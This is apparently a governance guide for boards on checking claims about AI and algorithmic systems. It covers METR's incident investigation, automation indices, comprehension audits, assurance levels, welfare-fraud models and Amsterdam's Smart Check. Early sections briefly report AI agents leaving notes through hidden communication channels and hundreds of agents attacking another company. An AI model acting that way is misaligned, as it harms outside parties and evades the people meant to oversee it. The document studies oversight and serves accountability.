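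LessWrong is an online forum where commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, because METR's access to the next incident depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Another objected that the method would fail badly if the models were conspiring, since one of them had analysed the evidence. A third thought the report had many limitations but was much better than having only OpenAI's account.

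The third reader has the strongest argument. One of the investigators writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that earlier reports of agents "leaving notes" for each other had sounded fairly minor, perhaps a garbled description of ordinary summaries. The investigators instead found several active communication channels. METR also worked under clearer terms than Second Sight did at the Post Office.

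The objection about goodwill is correct. More careful analysis would not resolve it, but a board could do so by appointing the investigators itself, letting them choose the period they examine and the questions they ask, and limiting redactions to security details and trade secrets. The board could also pay for another company's model to repeat part of the analysis, although leading models make many of the same errors.

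METR had called for a more regular process before it began work at OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that AI companies log all such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the investigations. A log would help a board ask whether an incident was part of a pattern, a question that METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover.

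### Checking the claim that Claude "leads" 26% of research

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates the company's research tasks on a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. Anthropic reported that 26% of its AI research and development had reached this level in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, where Claude at least collaborates. No measured area had reached AL5.

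Anthropic based the index on internal records, such as Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. To check the 26%, an outsider would need at least the following:

| What to obtain | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The list of tasks, and the weight of each | What the 26% is a percentage of |
| The original records for a random sample of tasks | Whether the evidence supports the ratings |
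| An estimate of the work that left no usable record | Whether the index leaves out discussions, or thinking that people did alone |
| The rating instructions, with borderline cases | Where AL3 ends and AL4 begins |
| The model and instructions used for each month | Whether a change of method caused part of the rise |
| Ratings of the same sample by outside experts who haven't seen the model's | How often the model is wrong, and in which direction |

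The weights could change the figure a great deal. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 tasks, and those 26 take an hour each while the other 74 take ten hours each. Claude then leads 26% of the tasks but only about 3% of the hours.

Rating errors could also distort the index. Suppose the rating model correctly labels 90% of the tasks that Claude led, but wrongly gives the same label to 10% of the others. If Claude led 20% of the tasks, the index would show 26%, with 18 percentage points from correct ratings and 8 from mistaken ones.

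The February figure is some evidence against errors on that scale. If the model had wrongly promoted 10% of tasks, the February figure would have been roughly 10% even if Claude had led no tasks, but Anthropic reported less than 1%. Such errors can't explain most of the rise unless Anthropic changed the method or many more tasks were close to the boundary by August. An outsider could test the first possibility by rating the tasks from both months again with one model and one set of instructions.

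Using work records may be better than asking staff for their impressions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines a risk report Anthropic published in February 2026, METR doubts the company's survey evidence because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thinks Anthropic's argument leaves out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A board that watches only for AL5 would miss the same possibility.

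Anthropic reported that, in a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and about 12% of the power used for research carried out by AI. The Business Times reports that Anthropic considers these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. A reviewer would need to see examples of how Anthropic classified such work before comparing its figures with another company's.

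Even with a perfectly accurate index, the board would still have to decide how to respond to it. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a value of its automation measures that would trigger limits on its work. They add that a person can supervise and approve Claude's work, as AL4 requires, without understanding it.

### Questioning the people responsible

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to check whether anyone understands the code. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also analyzed leading open-source AI projects and found that the volume of code had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line.

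An auditor would choose a "contribution", such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains a model, and question the people who directed the work and accepted the results. Their organisation would decide who attends, but the auditor could insist on anyone who played a material part. The meeting could last up to ninety minutes and would follow soon after the notice, so that nobody had time to cram. Participants could use software to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers.

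| Level of understanding | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep | The design, what the software does, and how the team did the work |
| Familiar | The main findings and the analysis of the results |
| Limited | The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour |

The team passes if, for each important aspect, at least one member can answer adequately. If no one can do so for a less important aspect, the team passes conditionally, with a deadline for fixing the gap.

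A serious gap would count as a failure, and the company would then have to pause the release of any system that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal testing, until the team fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases and add safeguards. The team could appeal to a review board, but the restrictions would stay in force during the appeal. Individuals would not face discipline for failing, since people who fear for their jobs have more reason to hide what they don't know.

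Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits are needed to find at least one failure, using the same arithmetic as for a sample of unflagged payments. If a quarter of a company's contributions would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of including a failure. If only 5% would fail, the company needs 90 audits for the same chance. Auditors with a budget of 17 would notice a widespread loss of understanding but could easily miss an early one. Bodkin and colleagues therefore also want them to look for warning signs, such as work that received little human review.

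The main attraction for a director is that the result is easy to read. She doesn't have to follow the code to learn that three of the 17 teams could not explain their own work. The consequences are also fixed in advance.

The audits can miss danger because a team can fully understand an experiment that is dangerous. At the "limited" level, people also don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, because often nobody in the industry can. In the ExploitGym case, an auditor could reasonably have asked which systems the agents shared and how many of the tasks were impossible. But a team could have answered both questions well without predicting that 700 agents would attack another company. Nobody has yet published a trial of the method.

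### Assurance levels and embedded evaluators

Two reviews can both conclude that a company's monitoring is sound after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues (2026) address this with four AI assurance levels, from AAL-1 (limited assurance) to AAL-4 (very high assurance). According to Bodkin and colleagues, auditors at AAL-2 and above need deep access for at least several months. They examine the company's systems and its governance, risk management, security and safety processes, and they can interview staff about how those processes work in practice.

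A board that receives an outside review should ask which level it reached. METR's six-day review fell well short of AAL-2, even though the investigators saw some very sensitive material. A review can examine one incident in detail and still reveal little about how the company normally manages risk.

Certificates can cause similar confusion. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Bodkin and colleagues explain that audits under this standard check whether management processes exist, but not whether staff understand what they are building. A director can therefore learn something about a company's procedures from its certificate, but very little about its monitors' recall.

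Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for an extended period. Anthropic plans to draw them from several organisations and give them access to processes, systems and data comparable to its employees' access, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. These evaluators would be well placed to carry out comprehension audits or to rate the tasks behind the 26%. They could also observe the company's routine work, whereas METR arrived after something had gone wrong.

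An embedded evaluator with the same access as employees may still have too little. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated the research model and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either, so an embedded evaluator with employee access could not have used it. The agreement should therefore let the evaluator request more access than employees have, and the board should hear about every refusal.

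Evaluators who spend months beside the same colleagues may also become reluctant to criticise them. Bodkin and colleagues recommend rotating auditors and having a separate board review their work. The company's directors could also require embedded evaluators to send their reports straight to them.

### Audits required by law

All these arrangements depend on companies' consent, which they can withdraw. Some researchers want governments to require outside checks by licensing private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to confirm that AI developers meet public standards. California's legislature has advanced a bill of this kind, SB 813, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*. Another California bill, AB 1405, was introduced in 2025 to make AI auditors enrol with the state and give the public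 a way to report their misconduct.

A register would help a board find an auditor and check for complaints, but it wouldn't give the auditor access to anything. Mandatory verification could secure access, and would partly answer the complaint that METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill. But if developers could choose and pay their own verifiers, a verifier that found too many faults might lose the work to a more lenient one. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by having a public body assign the verifiers, or by checking a sample of their reports, as the PCAOB does with audits of listed companies.

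## What to do when a conclusion cannot be checked

A committee can ask good questions, pay for tests and hear from an expert, and still not know whether the monitor's conclusion is right. It has to decide how to respond anyway, because noting the paper and moving on amounts to accepting the conclusion.

### Limits that no question removes

The hardest limit to overcome is the number of flags. Clearing the example's 10,790 flags at ten minutes each would take about 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work for one full-time reviewer. The reviewer would have to clear 43 flags every working day, with no spare time if a supplier doesn't answer the phone. If each flag took an hour, the company would need six reviewers.

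Lowering the threshold makes this worse. In the earlier example, moving it from 80 to 70 caught another 120 frauds but added 20,000 flags, or about 3,300 hours of review. Each extra fraud would take about 28 hours to find, compared with just over two hours for each of the 800 above the old threshold. The extra review may be worthwhile if the typical fraud is worth £50,000, but not if it is worth £50. However many questions the committee asks, it still has to choose between paying for more reviewers, accepting shallower checks and accepting more missed fraud.

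If the company pays suppliers every evening and investigators take three days to reach a flag, they can only help recover money that has already gone. Holding flagged payments until someone has looked at them would fix this, but it would also delay 9,990 sound payments a year.

Sometimes nobody can establish the right answer. A bank can confirm who owns an account, but two competent lawyers may disagree about whether an email hints at price-fixing. A test of an AI monitor that flags such emails then measures how often it agrees with whoever labelled the test emails.

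A vendor may also keep information secret no matter what overseers ask. Researchers who studied Denmark's welfare system asked NNIT, which develops fraud-control algorithms for it, about its contracts. According to their account on GIJN, a website for investigative journalists, NNIT cited confidentiality. A customer has more leverage than an outside researcher, but the vendor can still refuse.

Overseers depend on the people they oversee for evidence. Investigators write the case files used to judge their own work, and the data team extracts the records that an outside expert examines. A committee can choose its own sample and hire its own expert, but someone inside the company still has to hand over the data.

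### Does human review justify using the system?

Organisations often respond to doubts about a system by promising that a person will make the final decision. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that this promise can do harm. He studied 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings on government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some emphasise human discretion, and others call for "meaningful" human involvement. He found little evidence that people can do what any of these policies require.

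Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode risk scores that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. Green also relies on the apartment-price and beer-review experiments, so his case is not entirely independent of that evidence.

Requiring people to oversee a system they can't correct gives everyone a false sense of security. An agency can then adopt an algorithm it wouldn't trust to run unsupervised, and blame the person overseeing it when something goes wrong. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

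Courts can make the same mistake. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as it didn't determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if scores may never change a sentence, there is no reason to use them.

He wants to put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to show in writing that the decision is suitable for an algorithm, that this one is reliable, and that people can oversee it in the way proposed. Showing that people can oversee it would require experiments, ideally with members of the public first and then with the staff who would use the system. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Without such evidence, he argues, everyone should presume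 that human oversight will fail. If officials wouldn't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it.

A committee can apply this test to a monitor. Management would have to show, for instance, that investigators recognised 40 of the 48 planted frauds that the monitor flagged, rather than just say that its people review every flag.

Green's critique is about people who judge individual outputs as they appear. A board that decides whether the company should use a system at all is doing something closer to what he recommends than to what he criticizes.

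One reply to Green is that he expects too much of human oversight. Gaube and colleagues treat it as one layer of protection among several. They describe three increasingly demanding ways for it to be effective: taking over when a system fails, catching its errors, and working with it so well that the two outperform either alone. An investigator who catches half the errors may fall short of the hardest standard and still prevent much harm. Green himself cites a study in Allegheny County, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. Oversight may also deter fraud. A purchasing clerk who knows that someone phones suppliers about flagged payments takes a bigger risk by inventing a payment, though nobody can count the frauds prevented this way.

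Another reply is that people make mistakes without algorithms too. Green accepts this, and does not want to abolish human oversight or ban algorithms altogether. He suggests that state and federal agencies publish their plans and respond to public comments, as they do with new regulations. But this can be slow. In Caputo's example, changing one number in a US air-pollution standard took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble.

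These replies show that weak oversight can be worth keeping, but not that it makes a doubtful system safe to use. How much proof a committee demands should depend on who suffers from the mistakes. If a payments monitor only produces leads and the company keeps its other controls, a mistake mostly wastes investigators' time, and a modest test is enough. If managers suspend employees because of the monitor's flags, Green's burden of proof is about right.

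### Six possible decisions

The mildest option is to accept the conclusion for a limited purpose. If a seeded test shows that the monitor catches duplicate invoices but not inflated prices, the committee can rely on a clean result only for duplicates. It should also set a date when this acceptance expires, because people forget such limits after a paper has been through a few meetings.

The committee can instead use the monitor's results only to decide where investigators should look first, without treating a flag as proof or an unflagged payment as cleared. This makes sense when flagged payments are much more likely to be faulty than others, and when investigators have enough time and information to reach their own view. Investigators should also check some unflagged payments at random, because otherwise they won't see the faulty ones that the monitor missed.

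An independent control is the better choice when the monitor leaves a serious risk that another method can reduce. For example, before the first payment to any new supplier, staff could phone the supplier using a number from a public register. This would catch some fictitious suppliers even if the monitor failed completely.

A company is justified in replacing the system with a simpler one when nobody can adequately test or explain the current system and a readable model does nearly as well. It also has good reason to replace the system if the vendor refuses to allow testing. The company should run both systems on the same payments for a few months to learn what the simpler one misses before switching off the old one.

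Suspension is appropriate when there are signs of serious harm but the cause might be fixable, as when OpenAI deactivated its research model after the Hugging Face attack. It is also appropriate when a system's owners have missed a deadline for producing evidence. If the committee switches off a monitor, it has to decide what will check the payments in the meantime.

The committee should refuse a system outright if greater accuracy wouldn't make its use acceptable, or if its mistakes would do irreversible harm and nobody can check for them. *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (Vervloesem, 2020) describes a refusal that came late. From 2014, the Dutch government used a secret system called SyRI to combine personal data from different databases and look for possible welfare fraud. The government went ahead despite major objections from the data protection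 authority and the Council of State, and stopped only after campaigners took it to court.

A committee doesn't have to try these options in order. It should choose the mildest one that deals with the likely harm and record in the minutes how it chose.

| Decision | What the minutes should record |
|---|---|
| Accept for a limited purpose | The purpose, the uses it excludes, the evidence and the expiry date |
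| Use only to direct human work | Who reviews the flags, how many hours they have, and how many unflagged items they will also check |
| Add an independent control | The risk the monitor leaves, who runs the new control, and why both are unlikely to fail together |
| Replace with a simpler system | The measured difference in performance, and what the simpler system misses |
| Suspend | The reason, the temporary checks, the evidence needed to restart, and who will decide |
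| Refuse | The reason, whether new evidence could change it, and the known faults of whatever the company will use instead |

In a 2026 Board Agenda article, governance professors Nada and Andrew Kakabadse distinguish accountability from answerability. A board is accountable if its signature is on the approval, but it is answerable only if one of its members can explain in plain language why the decision was justified, even if it turned out badly. Minutes that read "The committee could not establish how much fraud the monitor misses, and will rely on it only for duplicate invoices until June" would help a member give that explanation, whereas "the committee noted the report" would not.

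The minutes should record each doubt and what the directors did about it, because a recorded doubt that nobody acted on can count against them in court.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam had more evidence about Smart Check, a model for finding incorrect welfare applications, than most overseers have had about an opaque decision. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the model's history.

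Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every application and passed the suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over the caseworkers' screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, with more of them finding errors, and hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

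The model scored each application on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets and any earlier benefits, and flagged scores above 0.56. The city chose a type of model whose scoring people can inspect, and left gender and nationality out of the features. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official entry on the model, explains that one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, another would investigate it, and a third would make the final decision.

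The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, which caused problems that careful design couldn't remove. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the model learned to predict whether staff would consider a case "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases had this label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice.

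The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates who advised the city, met three times and wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council also objected to the use of age as a sign of fraud and to the lack of transparency and democratic control. The city removed age and some other features but continued the experiment.

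### The bias tests and the pilot

Before using the model on real cases, the city ran it on recent applications and had experts re-investigate those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives the results, which are rounded here, for people with and without Dutch nationality.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of every 100 applicants | 35 | 53 |
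| Wrongly flagged, out of every 100 applicants | 14 | 18 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |

Non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged, but among flagged applicants, the Dutch were more likely to have been flagged wrongly. Fairness could mean equalising either rate. The city chose to equalise the number of wrongful flags per 100 applicants because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

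The developers gave some training cases more weight than others, depending on the applicant's nationality. Wrongful flags then became about equally common among people with Western and non-Western nationalities. But the two groups now differed more in the share of their flags that were wrong, and full-time parents fared worse than before. When groups differ in how often their applications contain errors, a model can't meet every definition of fairness at once.

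The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

In 2023 the city tried the adjusted model on nearly 1,600 new applications. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The bias had also reversed, so that women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others. The threshold was probably too low, because errors were much more common in the training data than in real applications. Raising it could have reduced the number of flags. The reversal is harder to explain, though some of it may have been chance, given so few applications.

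The published accounts of the pilot disagree. openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account is more convincing because they published their data. But they too depended on the city, which ran their tests for privacy reasons, gave them only totals, and couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results.

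The accounts also disagree about whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications as the model during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers completely. If so, nobody knows which applicants the caseworkers would have flagged, and any claim that one method beat the other compares results for different applicants. Having both review the same applications would have avoided this problem.

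The project's manager wanted another year or so to improve the model. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, recommended stopping, because the city hadn't shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

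By Green's standard, the city had to show that the model was fair and effective. It couldn't, so the decision to stop was sound. But stopping sent applications back to caseworkers who had shown bias in the city's own tests. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called it "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, then postponed it several times. A decision to refuse a system should include a plan and a date for dealing with the faults of the alternative.

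### Which objections needed technical knowledge

| Objection to Smart Check | What someone had to know to raise it | Technical? |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring every applicant is disproportionate | That about 3% of applications are fraudulent | No |
| Age should not count as a sign of fraud | The list of features | No |
| The project lacks democratic control | Who had approved it | No |
| Past investigations may pass on old prejudices | Where the training data came from | Slightly |
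| The model may be fair to migrants overall but unfair to migrant women | That testing one characteristic at a time can miss combinations | Yes |
| The threshold is too low | How the training cases differed from real applications | Yes |

The Participation Council raised the non-technical objections about a year before the pilot. Most were about whether the city should be doing this at all, a question no bias test could settle. If the city had decided that question first, it might have saved much of the money.

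The council suspected that the model would discriminate, but identifying the groups it discriminated against took data and statistics, and those groups changed between the first tests and the pilot. The council's correct prediction should also count for somewhat less because the project's manager believed the council would never have supported Smart Check. A group that opposes every system of this kind will be right about the bad ones even if it can't tell them from the good ones.

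Rotterdam dropped its welfare-fraud model in 2023 after journalists exposed its biases. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that people could have found those biases before the model went into use by examining its categories in light of the history of Dutch welfare. This is easier to say in hindsight, but laypeople in Amsterdam did pick out age from a list of features before that city's pilot began, and the city removed it. A company could show the features of its email monitor to a few staff representatives before switching it on, which would take an afternoon.
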